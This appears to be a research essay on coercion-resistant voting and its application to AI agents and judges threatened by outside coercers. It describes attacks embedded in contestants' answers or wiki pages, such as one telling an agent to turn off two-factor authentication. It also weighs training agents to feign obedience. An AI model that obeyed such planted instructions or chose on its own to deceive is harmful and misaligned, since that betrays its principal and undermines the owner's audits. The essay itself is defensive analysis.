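The paper tested the attack against voting patterns from Estonia's 2021 local election, in which about 95% of online voters voted only once. If the server added noise ballots in the same pattern, as Loki's designers suggested, about 84% of records would contain fewer than three ballots. The coercer's chance of success would be at least:

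| Ballots he has time to cast | Chance of replacing her vote |
|---|---|
| 3 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 53.7% |
| 1 | 26.8% |

If he guesses correctly, the server treats his ballot as hers and updates its record of her free ballots. The list she remembers is now wrong, so the server rejects anything she casts later, even if she gets a private moment at the end of the election.

Loki also doesn't prevent forced abstention. The server always adds at least one noise ballot for each voter, so a record with only one ballot at the end proves to the coercer that the voter abstained. A longer record doesn't prove that she voted, because the server may have added several noise ballots. But a vote buyer could still pay only people whose records prove that they abstained.

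The paper then proves a more general result. If a re-voting system counts each voter's last valid ballot and gives her no secret in advance, it cannot protect her against last-minute coercion. The coercer can exploit it in one of two ways:

- If a later ballot easily replaces an earlier one, he waits until she has voted and then casts his own.
- If a later ballot does not easily replace an earlier one, he votes first, and she cannot reliably undo it.

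Without a secret, the voter cannot evade the coercer, because the coercer could know everything she knows when voting opens. The proof also assumes that the system accepts correctly made ballots, handles each voter's signals separately, and has voters who might vote in either of the first two time slots. The paper argues that all known coercion-resistant designs meet its technical conditions. The theorem does not apply to a system that does not count the last valid ballot.

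Designers of online re-voting systems must therefore either assume, as VoteAgain does, that the coercer will leave before voting ends, or give voters a secret beforehand, as JCJ does. The paper's repaired version of Loki uses random credentials as the secret. Its server also adds a ballot to every voter's record at every time step, so the length of the record reveals nothing. Counting is faster than in a repaired version of JCJ, but voters have to trust the server more because it decrypts their credentials.

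### Can people use fake credentials?

A secret credential helps only if voters can obtain it privately and remember which of their credentials is real. *TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to issue real and fake credentials on paper in a registration booth, which voters enter without phones or other devices. The dissertation *Votegral* describes a complete online voting system that later incorporated TRIP.

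In the booth, a machine prints the first part of the voter's real credential. She then picks an envelope and scans the random code on it, and the machine prints the rest. The order matters because the machine must print the first part before it receives the code. If the machine were rigged, the part printed after the scan would almost certainly fail a later check on her own device.

To make a fake credential, the voter scans an envelope first, and the machine then prints everything at once. Because the machine already has the envelope's code, it can forge an answer that passes the same check. The finished papers look equally valid, so only the voter, who saw the order of the steps, knows which is real. She marks each envelope in a way she will remember and can give a fake credential to a coercer.

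*E-Vote Your Conscience* (Merino, Azhir and colleagues, 2024) tested the process with 150 people in a Boston park. All registered and voted in a mock election. For 120 of them, the process included fake credentials, which the researchers called "test credentials" so that they would not sound improper. The other 30 used the system without fake credentials.

Of the 120, 96% understood what fake credentials were for and 53% said they would make one in a real election. But 10% accidentally voted with a fake one. Across all 150 participants, 87% created their credentials without help, and 83% both created and used them correctly. They gave the system an average usability score of 70.4 out of 100, slightly above the industry average of 68.

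The 10% error rate is a serious weakness because the system can't tell a voter that she has used the wrong credential without also telling a coercer. Suppose 10,000 people vote, 53% of them make fake credentials, and 10% of those use a fake one by mistake. The system would silently discard 530 votes. If the mistakes were equally common among both candidates' supporters, they would reduce a lead of 600 by only about 32. But if one candidate's supporters made more fake credentials, perhaps because they faced more coercion, that candidate would lose more votes.

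Participants used the system once, with somebody nearby to help. The study therefore can't show whether voters would remember their real credential months later, or choose it correctly after a frightening encounter with a coercer. Practice might reduce the error rate, but time and stress could increase it.

Some evidence suggests that the protection would matter to people. In the study, 22% of those who used fake credentials had experienced coercion or vote buying or knew directly of a case. This 22% trusted the system about as much as voting in person on hand-marked paper ballots.

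### The protection that other voters provide

Even a perfect scheme has to publish a result, which can expose a voter. Suppose a coercer orders one person to abstain and knows that all 100 other voters will take part. If the total is 101, she disobeyed. Juels and colleagues explain that every election scheme has this limit. The less a coercer knows about how other people will vote, the better their votes hide her choice.

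The size of the risk is easy to calculate for two candidates when everybody votes. Suppose the coercer tells a B supporter to vote for A. Let *X* be the number of other people who vote for A. If she obeys, A gets *X* + 1 votes, and if she doesn't, A gets *X*. If the others vote independently and obedience and defiance are equally likely beforehand, the coercer's best chance of guessing correctly from the tally is

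½ + ½ × (the probability of the most likely value of *X*)

If eight other voters are each equally likely to choose A or B, *X* is most likely to be 4, with probability 70/256, or 27.3%. The coercer can therefore guess correctly 63.7% of the time. The table compares this with a group in which each of the other voters has a 95% chance of choosing the same candidate.

| Other voters | Evenly divided | Predictable |
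|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.7% | 83.2% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 59.0% |
| 10,000 | 50.4% | 50.9% |

In a large election, the tally barely helps the attacker, even if he can predict most votes. But on a small committee whose members usually agree, the tally can expose someone who votes differently. No encryption can prevent this if the committee publishes its full count.

An order to vote at random is harder to check from the tally. With two candidates, a random vote matches the voter's own preference half the time, which halves the coercer's advantage over a coin toss in guessing whether the voter obeyed. If she votes alongside eight colleagues whose votes he can predict, and he knows which candidate she prefers, he guesses correctly 66.6% of the time instead of 83.2%.

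He can do much better if the committee votes often. Suppose he knows exactly how everyone else will vote, so he can work out the target's vote each time. Over ten decisions, all her votes will match her known preferences if she always votes as she prefers, but the chance of this is only 1 in 1,024 if she obeys and votes at random.

JCJ reveals how many ballots the authorities discarded for invalid credentials, and this count can also expose a fake credential. If the coercer casts one ballot with the credential he received and the authorities discard exactly one, he knows the credential was fake unless somebody else could have cast the discarded ballot. Other voters, outsiders or the authorities can add fake ballots to create that doubt.

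Those extra ballots slow the count, so the authorities can add only a limited number. CHide reduces the need for them by counting repeated and fake ballots together, so ordinary re-voting also helps hide voters. But neither kind of ballot changes the candidates' totals, so they cannot hide a voter whose choice stands out in the result.

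## Protecting AI agents while their owners can still check them

Protecting an AI agent from randomization means hiding its choices from outsiders while still letting its principal see them. A voting system can hide a vote from everyone because the voter doesn't have to account for it to anyone, but an AI agent works for a principal who usually wants to know what it did.

The owner of a system has five main defences, in order of preference: publish only totals, replace an agent's choice without outsiders noticing, have agents report threats, count votes in a way that tolerates some random ones, or train agents to pretend to obey. The first two rank highest because they depend least on how the agent reacts to a threat. Nobody appears to have tested any of the five against a randomization attack on agents, so the evidence for them comes from voting theory and from experiments with other aims.

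### Publishing only totals

A committee can hide its members' votes by announcing only the winner, but a DAO has to do more because its votes carry different weights and its records are public. *Kite* (Nazirkhanova, Gunjur and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets DAO members delegate their votes secretly and can also hide how the delegates vote.

Kite keeps each delegate's voting power encrypted. For example, to give 10 tokens to the third of three delegates, a member posts encryptions of 0, 0 and 10, and the system adds them to the three stored totals without decrypting anything. Nobody else, including the delegate, learns which delegate gained. To vote yes in secret, a delegate posts an encryption of its full voting power for "yes" and an encryption of zero for "no". It re-encrypts its voting power first, because an exact copy of the ciphertext already on the blockchain would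 show which option received the votes. A committee then decrypts only the final totals.

The encrypted weights also stop a coercer from using the result to work out how delegates voted. If he knows that three delegates hold 50, 30 and 9 tokens, he can infer from a yes total of 59 that the delegates with 50 and 9 voted yes. In Kite he doesn't know the holdings. Nazirkhanova and colleagues suggest occasionally publishing rough figures so that members notice if one delegate becomes too powerful, but this would give the coercer part of the information he needs.

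Kite still allows some forms of coercion. The public can see whether a delegate voted, so a coercer can enforce an order to abstain. Nazirkhanova and colleagues also say that the system is not receipt-free, because a member can prove to whom she delegated. A delegate that encrypts its own vote could probably prove how it voted by revealing the random numbers it used, so it is safer for separate software to encrypt the vote and keep those numbers from the agent.

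The main drawback of secret voting is that members find it harder to hold delegates to account, a problem Nazirkhanova and colleagues warn about. In Nouns DAO, one of the organizations they studied, delegates cast 78% of the votes on the average proposal in August 2025. If voting there were secret, members who delegated their tokens could not see how delegates voted with them.

### The shuffled judge, redesigned

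The judge that compares shuffled answers is easier to protect because it has one owner. In the original design, the platform published the letter the judge picked, and a coercer could check every round. A safer version works like this:

1. The platform shuffles the two answers and asks the judge for a letter.
2. The platform encrypts the letter and the order of the answers with the owner's public key, and posts the result to a log.
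3. The owner decrypts the entries and checks the judge's work.
4. After many comparisons, the platform publishes how many each contestant won.

This directly changes the answer to one of the five exposure questions, namely which part of the choice an outsider can see. The coercer used to see the letter, and now he sees only that the judge gave a verdict. That changes a second answer, because the judge can now ignore him without his knowing and so look obedient while choosing freely. The other three answers stay the same. The coercer can still put a threat in a contestant's answer, his rule still has nothing to do with quality, and he can still pay the judge's operator, though he would no longer know what he was paying for.

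The platform shouldn't publish the winner of each comparison. A coercer who saw the winners but not the order couldn't check "always pick A", but he could demand that a particular contestant win.

Even totals can reveal whether the judge obeyed if they cover only its own verdicts. Suppose the coercer knows his entry would win 30% of honest comparisons. If the judge obeys by always picking A, the entry wins 50%. He then needs about 47 comparisons for an 80% chance of catching a judge that defied him, by the same calculation as for a delegate that votes yes 70% of the time. If ten judges share the work equally and he has threatened only one, obedience raises his entry's share from 30% to 32%. He would then need about 4,200 comparisons, and would have to know the honest share very precisely.

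The owner can still check the judge with the two-order test described earlier, by slipping some pairs in twice. The number of pairs she needs depends on how often an honest judge fails. At Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's failure rate, an honest judge would fail five pairs in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. At Llama 3 8B's much higher rate, she would need about 25 pairs for the same confidence. These figures assume that failures on different pairs are independent.

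The judge's operator still sees the judge's letters, and a coercer could pay for the operator's logs. Figuera criticizes such logs because an operator can rewrite them before the owner reads them. That also makes them poor evidence for a coercer, who can't tell a true log from one edited to please him. But he can tell them apart if the operator adds attestation or a notarized transcript to each verdict.

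### Replacing a choice without outsiders noticing

A coercer can sometimes see what the agent chose, for instance by watching its screen or copying its voting key. The principal can then use re-voting as a second defence, casting the later vote themselves.

Revoting may work better for agents than for people. A coerced voter has to cast the last ballot, because only that one counts and she and the coercer may both know the same secrets. An agent's principal can hold a key that the agent has never seen, and the counting rule can prefer her choice even if the agent votes later. The coercer then gains nothing by making the agent vote at the last moment. If he can also threaten the principal, she is in the same position as the coerced voter.

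The coercer must not be able to tell whether the owner replaced the agent's verdict. If the log gains an entry only when the owner overrules the agent, the coercer can look for that entry. When voting closes, the platform could instead add one encrypted entry for every verdict, containing either the owner's replacement or a dummy. It would also have to combine the entries without revealing them, so that only the totals are decrypted.

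Kite allows a weaker kind of replacement. A member can move her tokens from one delegate to another without either finding out. The public can see that she changed her delegation but not whom she chose. However, Kite counts voting power as it stood when the vote began, so if she discovers during a vote that a coercer controls her delegate, she can protect only later votes.

An owner can't undo some of an agent's actions. Algithami points out that a completed blockchain transaction is final, and that outsiders can read a pending one before it goes through. The owner therefore needs a chance to intervene before the agent submits a transaction. A company could hold supplier payments for a day with little harm, but a trading agent that waited a day would miss most of the prices it was meant to trade on.

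The owner also has to know which choices to replace, and checking them all would defeat the purpose of having an agent. A practical rule is to void every choice the agent has made since it last passed an audit. This throws out some honest choices, and it doesn't help against an agent that passes the audit and obeys the attacker only occasionally.

### Reporting threats to the principal

Hiding an agent's choices doesn't help if the agent believes a threat and obeys it anyway. The principal can respond only if she hears about the threat, so the agent should report it whether or not it gave in.

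OpenAI's rules for its own models, published as the Model Spec, support this. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) gave instructions in quoted text or tool output no authority by default, and told models to stop and alert a human if they had broken the chain of command. OpenAI rewrote the document in October 2026. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI now treats third-party manipulation as a main category of risk and asks models to flag evidence that human oversight has been compromised.

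One of the new examples, described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, resembles a threat hidden in a contestant's answer. A user asks an agent to apply the security rules on a company's internal wiki, but the rules on the page are to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. The agent should pause and ask for confirmation, because somebody may have hacked the page.

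An owner still has to test whether her agent behaves this way. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new rules.

The owner has to spend time checking reports, most of which are false alarms. Suppose a judge makes 10,000 comparisons, ten of which contain a real threat. If it reports 80% of the real threats and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other comparisons, the owner receives about 108 reports, of which eight are real. An attacker could cause more false alarms by planting harmless messages that look like threats.

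A threat in a shared document is easier to catch, because one report is enough to warn everyone. If 20 agents read it and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it, there is a 98.8% chance that at least one will. But copies of the same model may all react the same way, so the real chance could be as low as 20%.

The agent should report the coercer through a channel he can't see, and the owner's response should be hidden from him too. If she removes the agent as soon as it reports him, he learns that it told her. She can instead void its verdicts quietly and leave it running while she investigates.

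### Counting rules that tolerate some random votes

If some agents obey the attack despite these protections, the owner can still limit the damage with a counting rule that treats random votes as missing. Random votes usually harm a committee more than missing ones do.

The platform can show a judge every pair in both orders and count its verdict only if the same answer wins both times. A judge that always picks A chooses a different answer when the order is swapped, so its verdicts never count. In the committee of nine, where four agents follow such a rule, discarding their votes raises accuracy from 86.9% to 94.2%.

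The coercer could respond with a list of which letter the judge must pick in each round. If he knew that the same pair appeared in rounds 1 and 2, he could tell the judge to pick A and then B, and a random verdict would count. The platform should therefore scatter the two showings among other comparisons. A judge who followed the list would then pick the same winner both times for only half of the pairs, so the rule would still discard half of the coerced verdicts.

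This rule doubles how often the platform must run the judge. It also discards honest verdicts that change with the order, and for Llama 3 8B that would be most of them. Such verdicts are weak evidence about quality, so the loss may be smaller than it looks.

Teams that discuss their answers need a different method. Lee and colleagues designed one in which each agent scores the others' answers itself, ignores up to *F* of those that score lower than its own, starting with the lowest, and then revises its answer. On 30 common-sense questions, with the same mix of seven agents as in the maths test, all connected to one another, the honest agents' majority answer was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% under the method that trusted claimed confidence.

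The method takes *n*(1 + 2*T*) model calls for *n* agents and *T* rounds of discussion, so seven agents that talk for three rounds need 49 calls instead of seven. The designer also has to guess how many unreliable agents each member might hear from. The method only works on questions whose answers the agents can check. If two suppliers are equally good, a random choice between them won't get a low score.

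Discussion also makes secrecy harder to maintain, because the agents have to read one another's answers. A coercer with access to one agent may be able to see which answers the others favor.

### What the owner's proof gives a coercer

An owner needs good evidence to check her agent, and a coercer wants the same evidence. Figuera says a record of an agent's action should be impossible for the agent or its operator to forge, verifiable by the owner with public tools and her own keys, confidential, written by a separate party that was present, and available afterwards. If a coercer gets such a record in readable form, he can rely on it as much as the owner can.

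Encrypting the record for the owner prevents the coercer from reading it as long as the owner keeps her key secret. Sello, Figuera's protocol, also stops a coerced agent from sending the record elsewhere. The party that issues the agent's authorization token signs the owner's encryption key into it, so the agent can't substitute the coercer's key without invalidating the token. However, an owner who loses her key can never read her past records.

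Encryption doesn't help if the owner gives in or sells the evidence, but a designated-verifier proof might, because it would convince only her. One way to build this into the redesigned judge is to log the kind of commitment that Hirt and Sako used, which only the owner can open in more than one way. The platform would send her the true opening privately.

The platform doesn't have her key, so it can't switch the verdict later. A coercer has no reason to believe her, because she can switch the verdict whenever she likes.

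The private message is the design's weak point, because the owner can prove which opening was the true one if the platform signs the message or if she arranges for a notarized transcript of the connection. The design is therefore less effective at stopping an owner from selling proof to the coercer than at protecting one who wants to deceive him.

None of this hides an action that is itself public. If an agent places an order on a public blockchain, everyone can see the order, even if the agent's owner encrypts her record of it. A committee can decide in private and act through a shared account, so that observers see only the group's choice. An agent that acts alone in public has to rely on the other defences.

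A DAO's agents may answer to thousands of token holders. If every holder can read a delegate's votes, a coercer can buy one token and read them too. The members could instead let an auditor see the votes and publish only a summary, such as how often the delegate followed its stated policy. But they would then have to trust the auditor, and DAOs usually try to avoid relying on a trusted party.

### Training an agent to pretend to obey

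A human voter can escape coercion by pretending to obey, either handing over a fake credential or secretly voting again. An agent could protect its principal in the same way. Open refusal may lead the coercer to carry out his threat, while a false promise wastes his time or money and gives him reason not to trust the next agent he threatens.

This is dangerous because the owner would be training her agent to deceive. The agent would have to decide for itself who counts as a coercer, and if it mistook an unusual instruction from her for coercion, it might only pretend to follow it. She would also learn less from her audits, because an agent that can fake obedience to a coercer may be able to fake it to her. It is uncertain how far the effects of this training would spread to other situations.

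In the October 2025 edition of its rules, OpenAI told models not to mislead "the user, developer, or third parties" by default, which includes a coercer. This was a user-level rule, so users and developers could override it, but only with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a chatbot to hide which model it is based on, and the approved reply is a false "I'm not sure".

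The October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec makes honesty and transparency one of five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this includes being truthful about what the model does. An agent that falsely claimed to have obeyed would violate this requirement. Clubic gives the example of a user who tells an agent to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, when the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The agent may not invent a death in the family, even though the lie would help its user and hurt only the airline.

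But that user never explicitly asked for a lie. According to thezvi, users can still explicitly override user-level principles. If OpenAI has kept its rule on lying at that level, an owner could probably authorize her agent to mislead a coercer, but the agent should not decide to do so on its own. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to use judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. An owner who wants a particular response to coercion would do better to write it down than to rely on that judgment.

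If the coercer can't see the agent's choice, the agent can usually refuse to discuss it, which is more honest than lying. The 2025 edition ranks refusing to answer above lying, and ranks both above revealing confidential information. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can itself reveal information. If an agent says "I obeyed" when it did and refuses to answer when it didn't, the coercer can tell the two apart, so the agent has to give the same refusal whether or not it obeyed.

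If a coercer also punishes silence, the owner can put the deception in the surrounding software, for instance by having the platform accept a fake credential and discard the votes cast with it. The agent then doesn't have to lie or decide who deserves the truth, and the owner knows where the false record comes from. Training the agent itself to deceive is worth considering only if none of these measures is possible and the threatened harm is serious.

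### Why copies of one model give little cover

Copies of one model tend to vote alike, so they give each other much less cover than the same number of people would.

Suppose nine agents choose between answers X and Y, and the owner publishes the count. A coercer orders one agent to vote for X. If the other eight vote independently and are each equally likely to choose X or Y, the coercer's best guess about whether the agent obeyed, based on the count, will be right 63.7% of the time. If the other eight are copies that always vote together, he can always tell, even without knowing which answer they will choose, because X gets one or nine votes if the agent obeyed and zero or eight if it didn't.

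An order to vote at random takes a little longer to check. Suppose each of nine agents sees the answers in its own shuffled order, and the coercer tells one agent always to pick the first answer it sees. If it ignores him, it votes like the other copies and every count is 9 to 0. If it obeys, about half the counts are 8 to 1. After ten unanimous votes, he can be almost certain that it disobeyed. A single random vote can't overturn eight identical ones, but he can use this check to find out which agents obey before he targets enough of them to change the result.

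Real copies don't always agree, especially at higher temperatures, so the protection is slightly better than this. Using different models helps too, although the nine models in Kohli's study were equivalent to only about two independent judges. Publishing the winner without the count is simpler. The owner should keep the count for herself, because she should investigate an agent that often disagrees with its copies.

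### Acceptance tests

An owner can test these defences on a private copy of the system before relying on them. She needs to test both what she can see and what outsiders can see, because a system that deleted every verdict would be safe from coercers but useless to her. The limits in the table are suggestions, and she should adjust them to the stakes.

| What to test | How to test it | Sign of failure |
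|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Run 100 trials, making the judge follow "always pick A" in a random half. Give a tester everything an outsider could see. | The tester correctly identifies 59 or more, which would happen by luck about 4% of the time. |
| Proof to outsiders | Ask the owner and the operator to convince a tester of one true verdict and one false one. | The tester can tell which is true. |
| Replacement | Overrule a random half of the verdicts. | The number, size or timing of log entries shows which ones, or the final count ignores the change. |
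| Reporting | Hide threats in some of the answers. | The owner gets no report, or an outsider can see that she got one. |
| Counting | Make a known share of the agents follow an arbitrary rule. | Accuracy falls below the limit she set beforehand. |
| The owner's own check | Have a colleague secretly replace the judge with a program that always picks A. | She doesn't notice within the planned number of audits. |
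| Honesty towards the owner | Threaten the agent, then have the owner ask what it did. | Its answer doesn't match her decrypted record. |
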